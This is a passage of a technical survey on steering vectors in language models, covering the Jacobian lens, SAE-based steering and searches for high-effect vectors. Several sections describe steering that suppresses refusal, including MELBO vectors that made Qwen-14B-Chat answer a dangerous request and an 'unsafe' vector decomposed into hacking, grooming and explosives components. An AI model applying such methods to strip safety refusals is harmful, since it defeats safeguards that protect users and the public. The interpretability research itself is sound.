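In *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, Duan (2026) tried to predict how cleanly a feature steers. Duan added 300 features one at a time in each of four models and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how closely the logit changes in different contexts match their average direction. Collateral spread is the number of features in a later SAE that change noticeably. Duan also divided this number by the size of the logit change to compare features fairly.

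The predictors included crowding, the lengths of the encoder and decoder vectors, the overall size of the vocabulary projection, and how often features are active together. A simple regression on these predictors gave rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.59 with stability and 0.38 to 0.63 with the number of later features disturbed. The best single predictor of collateral spread was crowding in GPT-2 small, but the size of the vocabulary projection in Pythia-70M and Llama 3.1 8B.

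Duan then used the regression to choose from features that weren't used to fit it, and steered with them on new text. In GPT-2 small, the features predicted to be clean were more stable than those predicted to be messy (0.610 against 0.538) and had about 13% less collateral spread for the same size of effect. In Pythia only stability clearly improved, and in Llama only collateral spread did, falling by about a quarter. In Gemma 2 2B, collateral spread fell by 4% and stability didn't improve. The method still requires some interventions, because fitting the regression involves steering with a sample of features in each model.

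Even the features predicted to be clean had a stability of only about 0.2 in Gemma and Llama, on a scale where 1 would mean that every effect lay along the same line. This agrees with what Hoang and colleagues found by removing features. Ranking features in advance can help a researcher avoid the worst ones, but it can't make a feature's effect consistent.

These statistics predict the strength and spread of a feature's effects, but not what the feature means. Rotating every decoder direction in an SAE together would leave the cosine similarities between them unchanged, so crowding alone can't distinguish a refusal feature from one for French. The size of a vocabulary projection also doesn't show which tokens it favours. Khan and colleagues used harmful prompts to select features related to refusal, and steered with each one to measure how much it increased refusal.

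## Approximating the downstream effect with a linear map

Measuring a vector's effect means running the model with the vector added, usually on many prompts. A faster method replaces the later layers with one fixed matrix M and reads tokens from UMv instead of Uv, which vocabulary projection uses. Researchers compute M once, and each new vector then requires a single multiplication. The later layers aren't linear, so the result only estimates the vector's effect.

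### One path through an attention head

An attention head has two sets of weights. Its query and key weights set the attention pattern, which is how much each position draws on itself and each earlier position. Its value and output weights determine what the head copies from those positions, and together they amount to one fixed matrix, W_OV. *What Drives Representation Steering?* uses this matrix to follow a refusal vector s through a single head:

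steering value vector = (s ⊙ γ)W_OV

Here γ holds the learned gains of the normalisation step before the head, and ⊙ multiplies the two vectors element by element. The researchers added s at every token position, so the head's output gains a positive multiple of the same vector wherever it attends. The prompt changes the size of this extra output but not its direction. Projecting it onto the vocabulary therefore gives the same token ranking for every prompt.

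Multiplying by an attention head's weights made some unreadable vectors readable. In Gemma 2 2B, one refusal vector that the researchers had trained directly, without subtracting activations, projected onto tokens such as "disambiguazione", "httphttps" and "Lähteet". After multiplication by one head's weights, the same vector gave "prohibition", "forbidding" and "safety". Another head gave "integrity" and "honesty". In Llama 3.2 3B, an ordinary difference vector also became readable only after this step. The researchers selected these words from each head's top 20, so the full lists are noisier than these examples.

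One head in Gemma worked against the steering, apparently by removing concepts that other heads were adding. Its steering value vector looked incoherent until the researchers reversed the sign, which produced tokens related to harm.

The reading leaves out any change that steering causes in the attention patterns. To measure how much this matters, the researchers ran the model with and without steering for each new token, and forced the steered run to use the unsteered run's attention patterns. They also blocked other paths. The table shows how much of the steering effect each intervention removed, averaged over three models and two tasks (making the model comply with harmful requests and making it refuse harmless ones).

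| Change to the steered run | Average loss of steering effect |
|---|---|
| Freeze the attention patterns | 8.83% |
| Freeze everything that the heads copy | 64.00% |
| Remove only the steering value vectors | 47.00% |
| Remove s from the inputs to the MLPs | 45.17% |

Ignoring the attention patterns is therefore a reasonable approximation for refusal, though the loss reached 15% in one case. The steering value vectors account for most of steering's effect through the copied content. However, the head-by-head reading leaves out the vector's direct effect on the MLPs, which mattered almost as much, and whatever later layers do with a head's output. The study covers only refusal, at one layer per model.

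### The Jacobian lens

The J-lens covers every path from a given layer to the end of the model, but only for small changes. Researchers at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. For layer ℓ, they define the matrix

J = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t), over prompts and over all positions t and t′ with t′ ≥ t

Here h(ℓ, t) is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) is the final stream at the same position or a later one. The fraction is the Jacobian that relates them.

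Later positions are included because a model can represent information well before using it in its output. After the words "Marie Curie", the residual stream might contain information about radium, although the next word is probably a verb. An attention head can retrieve that information several words later. A lens based only on the next token would give it little weight.

Researchers calculate J with backpropagation, the method that also provides gradients for training:

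1. Run the model on a prompt and store the residual stream at every layer and position.
2. Take one coordinate of the final stream, add up its values at all positions, and compute the gradient of this sum with respect to every stored activation.
3. For each layer, average the gradients over positions. This gives one row of the layer's matrix for that prompt.
4. Repeat for every other coordinate, then average the matrices over prompts.

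A position can't influence earlier ones, so only terms with t′ ≥ t contribute to the sum in step 2. For prompts of equal length, summing instead of averaging multiplies J by a constant, which doesn't affect the ranking of tokens.

A model whose stream has 5,000 dimensions requires 5,000 of these gradient calculations per prompt, although each one covers all layers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic researchers used 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. They took gradients from the second-to-last layer because including the last one sometimes made the readouts noisier. A lens built from only ten prompts found known concepts better than the other lenses did, and using more prompts improved it modestly.

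To read an activation h, the lens replaces all later layers with J and then applies the model's usual last steps:

J-lens(h) = softmax(U · norm(Jh))

The softmax turns scores into probabilities, and norm is the final normalisation. Setting J to the identity matrix gives the logit lens, which therefore assumes that the later layers have no average first-order effect. In the last few layers, J is close to the identity, so the two lenses give nearly the same tokens.

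### Two ways to read a direction

Each token's J-lens vector is its row of the matrix UJ. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* also multiplies in the gains of the final normalisation. A small push along this vector raises the token's logit more, on average, than an equally large push in any other direction. *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) therefore calls it the token's "writing vector".

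The simplest way to interpret a steering vector v is to rank the tokens by the dot product of v with their J-lens vectors. This is the same as projecting Jv onto the vocabulary. A high score means adding a small multiple of v should raise the token's logit on average, either immediately or later in the text.

Researchers can also treat the J-lens vectors as a dictionary and use gradient pursuit to approximate v as a non-negative sum of a few of them. This usually gives a less repetitive list, because once "ocean" is in the sum, adding "sea" improves the approximation less. But vectors that add up to roughly v don't necessarily describe its downstream effect, as the two-number network from earlier shows.

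Suppose that network has a second token, "no", whose logit is the final value of h₂. Averaging the Jacobians at the states (0, 0) and (0, 2) gives J-lens vectors of (1, 1.5) for "yes" and (0, 1) for "no". The steering vector v = (0, 1) has a dot product of 1.5 with "yes" and 1 with "no", so the ranking puts "yes" first. But v equals the J-lens vector for "no", so the best sparse sum contains only "no". The ranking estimates v's effect on every token, while pursuit approximates v as a sum of a few J-lens vectors and can leave out a token that v strongly promotes.

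*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* uses both readings. For each of 31 languages, it extracts the direction that separates Qwen3-32B's default assistant behaviour from role-playing. The first word from pursuit was "recommendations" or "policies" in 26 of the languages. The ranking had nouns related to assistance at the top and Chinese literary terms at the bottom. The bottom is informative here because role-playing lies at that end of the direction, and non-negative pursuit couldn't have shown those terms.

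### Comparing the three lenses

The Anthropic researchers compared the J-lens with the logit lens and the tuned lens on six sets of prompts. Each prompt required the model to work out an intermediate concept that appeared in neither the input nor the answer. In one prompt, the intermediate concept was the planet Mars and the answer was "red". Across successive layers, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and "red" in later layers but gave meaningless fragments in the first 58% of the model. The tuned lens skipped the intermediate concept and showed "red" from 38% of the way through.

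The J-lens ranked the unstated concepts higher than the other lenses did on all six sets. Its lead over the logit lens was small for two-step factual questions and word associations, but substantial for translation, arithmetic, rhyme and spelling errors. The tuned lens came last and recovered almost none of the concepts on two of the sets.

The Anthropic researchers also tested whether the model uses the corresponding vectors by ablating each lens's vector for the unstated concept. On two-step questions, ablating the J-lens vectors changed the output about twice as much as ablating the other lenses' vectors.

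They then tried replacing one concept with another. Let V be a matrix whose two columns are the J-lens vectors for the original concept and its replacement. The swap works like this:

c = V⁺h, and h becomes h + V(c′ − c)

V⁺ is the pseudoinverse of V, so c holds the two coefficients that best describe h in terms of these vectors. The vector c′ is c with its two entries swapped. The part of h perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. On the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6.

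Across 50 two-step prompts, such swaps produced the expected new answer 54% of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. Swaps along logit lens or tuned lens vectors succeeded substantially less often in all three models. Swapping the intermediate concept also worked at earlier layers than swapping the answer, which suggests that the "spider" vector wasn't simply encoding the answer "8".

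The J-lens did worst at predicting the model's next token. The logit lens was closer to the final prediction through most of the network, and the tuned lens, which is trained for this task, was best at every depth. The researchers consider the J-lens's poor score desirable, because a lens that shows the current step shouldn't already show the final answer. This is reasonable, but then next-token accuracy can't validate the J-lens. Most of the evidence for it comes from prompts with known intermediate concepts, and the researchers chose only concepts that are single tokens.

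Other comparisons are less favourable to the J-lens. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) looked for prompts on which the model Minerva-7B represented the right answer without giving it. In the layers where the lenses found most cases, the J-lens found 25 and plain projection found 21. In the four additional cases, the J-lens ranked the right token 8th or 9th and projection ranked it between 17th and 21st, so the difference depended partly on counting only tokens in the top ten. The failed replication on GPT-2, where the logit lens did far better, suggests that the J-lens's advantage doesn't extend to every model.

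### A small part of a concept vector can have most of the effect

The intervention tests above used J-lens vectors, but most of an ordinary concept vector's length lies outside any sum of a few J-lens vectors. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* measured how much of the concept vector's effect also comes from the part outside such a sum.

The researchers made concept vectors by the usual subtraction, then used gradient pursuit to split each one into the closest sum of 16 J-lens vectors and a remainder. The J-lens part typically had only 6–7% of the concept vector's variance (its squared length).

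They then asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as sports, and name it. Before it answered, they swapped its choice for another item, using either the J-lens part of the concept vectors or the remainder. They scaled every change to the same size. The new item appeared among the model's top five predictions in 59% of trials with the J-lens part, 5% with the remainder, and 88% with the J-lens vectors for the items' names.

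Even the remainder's small effect depended on J-lens directions. When the researchers held the relevant J-lens coordinates at their original values in every layer, swapping along the remainder had no effect. Later layers apparently used the remainder to reconstruct the concept in a form the model could report.

The J-lens part has 6–7% of the vector's squared length, so it is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, and scaling both parts to equal length enlarged it nearly fourfold relative to the remainder. The experiment shows that the J-lens part is much more effective than the remainder at equal length, but it doesn't measure how much each part contributes when someone adds the original vector.

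The test also favours the J-lens because the researchers counted a swap as successful if the model became likely to output a particular token, and J-lens vectors are by definition directions that make the model output particular tokens.

A second experiment partly avoids this problem. The researchers built vectors for the unstated step in 90 two-step questions, using prompts that implied the same concept in different ways. Replacing China with France had to change the answer to a question about the country, so promoting the word "France" wasn't enough.

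The J-lens part had only 10–15% of the squared length in this experiment, but swapping along it produced the expected answer in 61% of trials, compared with 28% for the remainder. When the researchers held the concept's J-lens coordinates fixed, the remainder's success rate fell to 6%. The gap between the two parts is smaller than in the first experiment, but it is better evidence that the model uses these directions for more than naming things.

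An SAE reconstruction could therefore reproduce 90% of a concept vector's squared length and still miss most of the part that determines the model's report.

### What averaging keeps and removes

The Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both a vector's general effect and how the model uses the vector in that prompt. Averaging over prompts is meant to keep the general effect. *How to track your tangent space* (2026) instead used the exact Jacobian at each activation in Qwen, OLMo and Llama models, and suggests that context-specific information adds noise to these local readouts.

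However, an average of many matrices need not resemble any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, illustrate this in four open models by comparing how strongly the average and individual Jacobians stretch vectors. They also derive which directions the average favours. For a direction v of length one, the size of the average effect is

|Jv| = a × ρ_τ × ρ_c

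The first factor, a, is the average size of the effect across prompts and positions. The other two factors lie between 0 and 1. ρ_τ is high if the effect has the same direction at each later position, and ρ_c is high if it has the same direction in each prompt.

Suppose v has an effect of size 1 in each of 100 prompts, and these effects are all perpendicular to one another. Their average has a length of only 0.1, so v would appear weak under the J-lens despite its effect of size 1 in every prompt. The pointer-like features described earlier might behave somewhat like this. If v has opposite effects in two equally common kinds of prompt, the average is zero.

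Ostrow and colleagues created such a case with artificial sequences generated by hidden states. A visible signal indicated whether the sequence showed a given state correctly or inverted. For an ideal predictor, the same observation therefore has opposite effects depending on the signal. If correct and inverted observations are equally common, these effects cancel in the average, even though the predictor uses every observation.

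They then trained small transformers on the task. As the theory predicted, the J-lens ranked states with consistent effects above states with inconsistent ones, but the cancellation was less complete than in the ideal predictor.

In the four open models, J-lens directions had more consistent effects than random directions. They also followed the predicted order more closely than directions from standard methods for finding large or slowly changing patterns in the activations.

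The formula has no term for how much the activations vary along v, so a direction the J-lens favours can account for almost all of their variance or almost none. This is consistent with the small J-lens parts of the concept vectors, and it means that accounting for little of the variance is not evidence against the lens.

Averaging the effects differently would reveal other directions. Ostrow and colleagues propose weighting the effects at successive positions by a wave before averaging, which emphasises effects that change quickly from word to word. This might work better for syntax than the ordinary J-lens, which emphasises lasting content such as a document's topic. So far they have tested the idea only on the artificial task.

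One can also freeze the attention patterns while computing the gradients, which the Anthropic researchers found could make J-lens vectors slightly more effective in ablation tests. Together with the refusal study, this suggests that changes in where a head attends often matter less than changes in what it copies.

### Average slopes and best-fit lines

A Jacobian describes small changes, but the J-lens readout multiplies an entire activation by J. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, explain when this is justified. Let y be the average of the final stream over the current and later positions. The best linear prediction of y from h, in the least-squares sense, uses the matrix

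W = Cov(y, h) Cov(h)⁻¹

Cov stands for covariance. If the activations follow a Gaussian distribution, a multidimensional bell curve, W exactly equals the average Jacobian. The J-lens would then be the best linear predictor of the model's future states.

For other distributions, the two can differ. In the two-number network, suppose h₁ is always 0 and h₂ is 0 on half of the prompts and 4 on the other half. The "yes" logit has a slope of 0 at h₂ = 0 and 3 at h₂ = 4, so the average slope is 1.5. But the logit rises from 0 to 9 between those two points, so the best-fit line has a slope of 9/4, or 2.25.

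Ostrow and colleagues object that transformer activations are far from Gaussian, because a few values are orders of magnitude larger than the rest. Yan and colleagues accept that this causes an error. They estimate it for Qwen3-8B, along with the error that any linear map makes because the later layers are nonlinear. Both errors were largest in early layers and shrank towards the output.

The average slope, J, is the right quantity for predicting the mean effect of a small push along a steering vector, so its difference from the best-fit line, W, isn't necessarily a fault in the J-lens for someone interpreting that vector. W can reflect correlations in the data, a weakness it shares with the tuned lens.

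Yan and colleagues also found that a small share of position pairs accounts for most of the Jacobians' total size. Many of these pairs link a position to itself or to a nearby one. Others involve a few positions that influence much of the later text or depend on much of the earlier text.

Rebuilding the lens from only the largest 20% of pairs increased the number of combinations of layer and position where the right intermediate concept was in the top ten, from an average of 18.7 per prompt to 22.1. The average fell to 16.5 when only the largest 1% were kept, so some of the weaker pairs are useful. The filter also slightly reduced the count on two-step questions, so it doesn't improve every kind of reasoning.

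### Missing words and empty layers

When a word takes several tokens, the J-lens shows only a fragment of it, as vocabulary projection does. Claude's J-lens shows "black" for "blackmail" and "phot" for "photosynthesis".

The Anthropic researchers propose a "template lens" for longer words. They have Claude write passages that naturally lead up to a word but stop just before it, and average the activations at the end of these passages. The word's vector is then

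(Σ + λI)⁻¹(average for this word − average for all words)

Here Σ is the covariance of the activations, and λ is a small constant. The formula has the same form as the concept detectors that Sadeghi and Becker studied. On two-step questions, the template lens worked about equally well for concepts of one to four tokens, while the J-lens became much worse as the concepts got longer. Replacing "Tchaikovsky" with "Beethoven" changed the model's answer about a composer's nationality from Russian to German, but swapping the first tokens of the names didn't.

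Because the template lens is another fitted detector, it sometimes shows the final answer too early, as the tuned lens does. Researchers also have to choose its words in advance and run the model a few hundred times for each word.

The J-lens is also useful only in some layers. In the last few, it mostly shows the token the model is about to write, which Barez and colleagues count as a weakness. In roughly the first third of Sonnet 4.5, its readouts are mostly noise. Either the model doesn't yet represent anything there that it could put into words, or it does and the lens doesn't recover it.

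One experiment offers some support for the first explanation. The Anthropic researchers replaced a country's name in the input with a mixture of the vectors for two countries, and gradually changed the proportions. In early layers, the activation moved smoothly from one country to the other, but from about 38% of the way through the model, it switched sharply. They measured this without the J-lens, yet the sharp switching starts at about the depth where J-lens readouts begin to make sense.

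The errors that Yan and colleagues measured support the second explanation, though both explanations could be partly true. Either way, an unreadable J-lens list doesn't show that an early steering vector is meaningless. Nadaf's function vectors worked best in the first quarter of the model. If the models Nadaf tested follow the same pattern as Claude, the J-lens is least informative there.

Some readouts in the middle layers are also hard to understand. The Anthropic researchers don't know whether these are noise, concepts without a one-token name, or real content they fail to recognise, and haven't measured how common such readouts are.

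Interpretability researcher Neel Nanda and two collaborators reproduced several of the main findings in the open model Qwen 3.6 27B, using only 25 prompts. Nanda still expects the J-lens to miss some concepts and falsely detect others, because averaging Jacobians over ordinary text is a crude way to find a concept's direction.

Nanda expects these errors to matter more for interventions than for reading. Ablating a slightly wrong vector removes only part of the concept, and adding the vector also adds its error. A failed intervention with a J-lens vector is therefore only weak evidence that the model doesn't use the concept.

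### Checking the estimate against measured effects

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) tested the J-lens's predictions by steering 19 language models of 410 million to 14 billion parameters. It added the J-lens vectors for 300 words, one at a time, about halfway through each model, and measured the effect on a fixed list of 1,500 words.

The J-lens predicts that adding one word's J-lens vector will most promote the words whose own vectors have the largest dot products with it. After correcting for each word's average shift, the predicted and measured changes had an average rank correlation of 0.70. Shuffling the words reduced this to between 0.01 and 0.04. In 18 of the models, steering made the chosen word the top candidate for 92–100% of the words tested. Qwen3-8B was the exception, with only 52% at the same depth but 98.7% at a later layer.

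This is good evidence that a linear map can predict which words a push will promote. But a rank correlation doesn't test whether the predicted changes have the right size. J-lens vectors are also the directions for which the lens should work best. Any sum of a few of them leaves out most of a typical concept vector, so predictions for ordinary steering vectors could be worse. Strong pushes are also a problem because they can take later layers past thresholds that the average slope doesn't reflect, as in the two-number network.

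## Measuring and decomposing the full downstream effect

Researchers can capture thresholds and every other nonlinear effect by running the model with and without the vector and describing the difference. They don't need to assume anything about how the later layers work, but the result depends on the prompts, how strongly they apply the vector and what they record.

### Prompts, strength and output

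The effect of a vector that stops a model from refusing is visible only on prompts the model might otherwise refuse. *Power Steering* (2026), a post about a search method described below, reports the clearest effects on prompts with "decision forks", where the model has two competing ways to respond. On coding and storytelling prompts, its vectors mostly changed format and style. Effects also differ between prompts of the same kind (Braun, 2026, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*), so researchers usually average over many prompts.

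Using the same vector length at every layer can be misleading. In Qwen3-8B, the size of the MLP outputs varies about fiftyfold between layers. Vectors of one fixed length made the text incoherent when added to early layers and had artificially weak effects in late ones. Setting each vector's length to 0.35 times that of the residual stream fixed both problems.

Logits are the easiest output to record, but they cover only the next token. *Power Steering* used the KL divergence, which measures how far the steered next-token probabilities are from the unsteered ones. A large divergence sometimes came only from a formatting change, or from one nonsensical token followed by the usual answer.

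Later activations show how the effect of an intervention changes as it passes through the model. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) compares the shift in activations at each token with the average shift, layer by layer, to see how consistent its direction remains. Researchers still need another way to work out what the shift means.

Generated text includes effects that a single pass through the model cannot show, because each word the model generates becomes part of the input for the next. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) generated full answers to check that steering changed more than token probabilities. In Llama 3.2 1B, subtracting a refusal direction at layer 0 left the answers unchanged, while doing so at layer 13 stopped the refusals.

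### Reading steered text with a sparse autoencoder

Chalnev, Siu and Conmy (2024), in *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features*, turned differences in generated text into a list of SAE features. They worked mainly with Gemma 2 2B and a 16,384-feature SAE at layer 12, and measured a vector's effect as follows:

1. Generate many short texts with the vector added at layer 12, and many without it.
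2. Feed all the texts back through the model and encode the layer 12 activations with the SAE.
3. Average each feature's coefficient over all positions and texts, and subtract the unsteered average from the steered one.

In symbols, with f(x) for the SAE coefficients of an activation x, the effect is

y = E[f(x), steered texts] − E[f(x), unsteered texts]

The list y has one number for each feature. Because the SAE encodes ordinary activations before the subtraction, y avoids the bias and sign problems that Mayne and colleagues found when they encoded steering vectors directly.

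The usual feature labels also suit this method better, because they describe the text that activates a feature, and y measures how much more of that text the model writes.

One feature in Gemma 2 2B is active on months that follow a day, as in "1st of January". When Chalnev and colleagues steered with its decoder direction, the model wrote the digits of years. The affected features included those for the number two, a space before a number and the last digit of a year. Similarly, steering with a feature for the word "say" increased a feature for "hello". Both features seem to pass later layers information about what has just appeared in the text, like the "primary" feature described earlier.

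The largest number in the list isn't always informative. For the month feature, the largest was more than three times the next, but it belonged to a feature that is active on 45% of tokens and has no clear pattern. The SAE also can't detect a change in the text if it has no feature for it, and very strong steering may produce text unlike anything in the SAE's training data.

Comparing features by their effects can reveal relationships that comparing their directions misses. In an early experiment on the first Gemma 2B model, the researchers started from a wedding feature and looked for related ones by hand. Searches by decoder direction and by effect both found features for marriage, wives and husbands, but only the search by effect found features for wedding invitations, ceremonies, venues and in-laws.

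### Designing a vector from measured effects

Chalnev and colleagues also used these measurements to build new steering vectors, a method they call SAE-Targeted Steering. They measured the effects of 50,000 vectors, taken from the decoder of a larger SAE, and fitted a linear map:

ŷ = xM + b

Here x is a steering vector scaled to length one, M has one column for each feature, and b is a list of constants. The J-lens is also a linear map, but it averages the slopes for very small pushes, while M comes from pushes at realistic strengths and the text the model then wrote.

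The obvious way to design a vector is to invert the map, solving for the x that should raise one feature and leave the rest unchanged. This worked badly. Chalnev and colleagues had more success with a simpler formula for a target feature j:

s = Mⱼ/|Mⱼ| − Mb/|Mb|

Mⱼ is column j of M. The first term is the direction with the largest predicted effect on feature j, regardless of its effect on other features. The constants in b describe changes that occur with almost any steering vector, such as shifts in very common features. The second term steers against these changes.

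According to the researchers, the first term can ignore side effects because they added each of the 50,000 vectors at the strength that raised the model's average next-token loss by 0.5. A vector that disturbs many features reaches that loss increase at a low strength, so its measured effect on feature j is small. The fit treats all the vectors as having length one, so Mⱼ favours directions that change feature j without disturbing much else.

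The researchers tested the vectors on nine topics, including weddings, London and anger, by having the model continue the words "I think". A judge model rated how well each text covered the topic and how coherent it was, and the two ratings were multiplied. At the best strength for each topic, SAE-Targeted Steering averaged 0.360, compared with 0.217 for ordinary difference vectors, 0.129 for decoder directions and 0.120 for the inverted map. The largest gain was for London, where it scored 0.538 and the difference vector scored 0.048. Results with the opening "Surprisingly," were similar.

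In Gemma 2 9B, SAE-Targeted Steering still had the best average, but difference vectors did better on four of the nine topics and about equally well on a fifth. All of these tests used base models and texts of only 32 tokens, so they are weak evidence of how well either method would steer a chat model through a long answer.

Part of the mismatch between a feature's direction and its effect may be the same for every feature. Chalnev and colleagues found the single rotation that brings decoder directions closest to the corresponding columns of M, and used it to design vectors for the same topics. The rotated vectors averaged 0.312, compared with 0.129 for unrotated decoder directions. Some of this gain could come from the second term of the formula, which they subtracted here too.

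Soo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Steering of Large Language Models with Feature Guided Activation Additions*, reuse the fitted maps with many target features at once. They encode examples with and without a behaviour and take the difference between the average coefficients. They then remove features that are active on more than 1% of tokens or respond mainly to the start-of-text marker, and keep the largest remaining increases and decreases. The table shows their average scores on the same nine topics.

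| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Difference vector | 0.220 | 0.273 |
| SAE decoder direction | 0.140 | 0.227 |
| SAE-Targeted Steering | 0.365 | 0.347 |
| Feature Guided Activation Additions | 0.470 | 0.398 |

The new method had the highest score on eight topics in the smaller model but only four in the larger one. With all four methods, including the new one, scores on general knowledge tests fell sharply once the strength of the push exceeded about 50.

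### Splitting a vector and naming the parts

Unlike SAE-Targeted Steering, which produces a vector for a given concept, *Disentangling Steering Vectors* looks for the concepts in an existing vector. It uses geometry to find candidate directions, then names them by their effects.

The method trains a small SAE with 16 directions on differences between similar activations from two sets of texts. It matches activations at the response tokens by cosine similarity, so paired activations often represent similar tokens and their difference should mostly reflect the context. About four directions are active at a time. The decoder has no constant term, so it has to reconstruct each difference from the directions alone.

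After the researchers rescaled the original steering vector to a typical length, the SAE reconstructed it with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, using 9 to 14 of the 16 directions. A reconstruction with that similarity has an error at least about 28% as long as the vector.

Up to this point, nothing has measured what the directions do. GPT-5.4 next names each direction by comparing steered and unsteered responses to ten general instructions. The filtering then has three steps:

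1. Judge models decide whether each named concept is relevant to the positive set of texts.
2. The researchers steer the model on 128 new instructions. A judge scores each response from 0 to 2 for how well it matches the name, and the average must exceed 1.
3. Judges see all the remaining names together and vote for a set without overlaps. A direction needs more than half of the votes.

The first step would discard a direction with a strong but unexpected effect, so it is unsuitable for finding side effects. The added vector is also large, at 0.8 to 1.0 times the length of an average activation, and a smaller one might have a different effect.

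The researchers applied the method to a medical vector, made by subtracting general responses from answers to biomedical questions, and to the unsafe vector mentioned earlier. The table lists some of the components they found.

| Vector | Model and layer | Components |
|---|---|---|
| Medical | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | Cell signalling and gene regulation; treatments and procedures; research findings; diseases and complications |
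| Medical | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | Clinical treatment; scientific evidence; the word "patients"; immunology and inflammation |
| Unsafe | Qwen2.5-7B, layer 20 | Manipulative relationships; propaganda; computer break-ins; claims that a request is illegal; secret communication |
| Unsafe | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | Disruption; grooming; hacking; explosives |

The claims of illegality belong to the rejection components that, as described earlier, can work against the rest of the unsafe vector.

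The researchers also tested whether each component had a consistent effect. For each of 128 instructions, a judge named the main concept that steering had introduced, and the researchers measured how similar the names were. The original vectors scored 0.14–0.24 in seven of the eight combinations of vector, model and layer, and their components averaged 0.29–0.55. The eighth combination, the unsafe vector at layer 13 of Qwen, scored 0.504, above its components' average of 0.438, because the vector mostly made the model write about cyberattacks.

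The filter explains some of this improvement, since it keeps only directions with fairly consistent effects. When the researchers replaced the SAE's directions with randomly chosen differences, the differences that passed the filter also tended to score higher than the original vectors. But only 13 passed in total, compared with 36 of the SAE's directions, and they were usually less consistent.

The geometric step and the number of directions also affect which concepts appear. Singular value decomposition finds perpendicular directions that account for as much of the differences as possible. Its directions were about as consistent as the SAE's but often represented different concepts. For the unsafe vector at layer 23 of Llama, it gave only one usable direction, for the word "online". An SAE with 64 directions instead of 16 had separate directions for malware, software vulnerabilities and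 denial-of-service attacks.

### What a judge can add

The phrase a judge model writes after reading two texts can include things that steering didn't cause. In the consistency test, the judge had to name a concept for every instruction. For the medical vector in Qwen, its answers included "immune response" and "mouse model", but also "two horses", "vacation day request" and "rapier attack roll". The last three probably came from the instructions. The original vector's low consistency may therefore partly reflect the requirement to always name a concept, as well as a mixture of concepts in the vector.

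A judge can also add its own interpretation of the text. With a different random seed, the judge named one component of the medical vector "Fabricated factual details". The responses may well have contained false details, but the judge needed its own knowledge to decide that they were false. A person or model without that knowledge could have called the same text unusually specific.

Quality ratings have a similar problem. Chalnev and colleagues found that steering with only the second term of their formula, −Mb, raised the coherence rating from 0.64 to 0.72 but also put a proper noun in almost every text. They suspect that the judge may have rated text with names higher even if it was no more coherent.

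The 128 new instructions in *Disentangling Steering Vectors* help catch names that fit only the first ten responses. They can't show that a name is the best one, because a broad name such as "medical terminology" could also score well on responses about cell signalling. The study has no human labels and doesn't report how often the judges agreed.

### Searching for vectors with large effects

All the vectors so far began with a chosen concept, a pair of text sets or an SAE. It is also possible to search directly for vectors that change later layers as much as possible, and find out afterwards what they do. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) introduced this approach, known as MELBO. In its simplest form, it looks for a vector θ at an early layer that maximises

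|hₜ(with θ) − hₜ(without θ)|², with the length of θ fixed at R

where hₜ is the activation at a later layer t, and the total covers all token positions. The search starts from a random vector and improves it by gradient ascent. Different starting points can lead to different vectors, and requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones makes the results more varied. The researcher then generates text with each vector and reads it.

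The length R has to be large enough to change behaviour but small enough to keep the text fluent. Random vectors of the same length usually left the model's answer unchanged or only rephrased it. The post argues that a direction with an unusually large effect for its length must be one that later layers use. Most of the 32 vectors found in Qwen-14B-Chat using a single dangerous request still only reworded the refusal. A few stopped the model from refusing, and some of those made it answer as if the request were about a fantasy game.

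In the base model Qwen-1.8B, one vector raised accuracy on a type of arithmetic problem from 11% to 63% by making the model work step by step. The researcher found the vector by searching with one problem, without specifying what to look for. *ARENA4.0 Capstone*, a week-long replication, also found several meaningful vectors among 128 in Llama 3.2 1B.

*Power Steering* uses a linear approximation of this search. For small pushes, the change at the later layer is Jθ, where J is the Jacobian between the two layers for that prompt. The best θ is then the direction that J stretches most, known as its top right singular vector. To find it without computing J in full, start with a random v and repeat

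v ← JᵀJv / |JᵀJv|

Each step enlarges the parts of v that J stretches most, relative to the rest. About 15 passes through the model give a dozen such vectors for one pair of layers. The method doesn't determine whether to add or subtract a vector, and the two can have different effects. The post's full survey of layers tested only one sign, so it may have missed some behaviours.

In Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the best vector from 378 pairs of layers raised arithmetic accuracy from 6% to 90%. The same vector lowered accuracy on harder word problems from 79% to 68%, possibly because its strength was wrong for them.

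The post also checked whether the model's unsteered activations contained this direction. On similar arithmetic problems, their component along it was 3.68 times as large as along random directions, compared with 0.60 times on word problems without mathematics. This is better evidence than the size of the direction's effect alone that the model ordinarily uses it, though the activations could contain the direction without later layers using it.

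Ayyub and Strand (2026), in *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, compared the linear search and MELBO with ordinary difference vectors in Qwen3-14B, on seven tests of behaviours linked to AI risk. Both searches steered more strongly than difference vectors. The linear search was close to MELBO on logit measurements, but MELBO did modestly better when a judge rated generated text.

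These searches measure how much the later layer changes but don't describe the change. *Deep Causal Transcoding* adds a description by approximating the change as

Σ aᵢ σ(vᵢ · θ) uᵢ

Each vᵢ is a direction at the early layer, uᵢ is the change it produces at the later one, aᵢ sets the size, and σ is a simple function such as an exponential. The vᵢ worked as steering vectors, and ablating the uᵢ changed behaviour predictably. This method decomposes the effect itself, whereas *Disentangling Steering Vectors* decomposes activation differences and measures effects afterwards.

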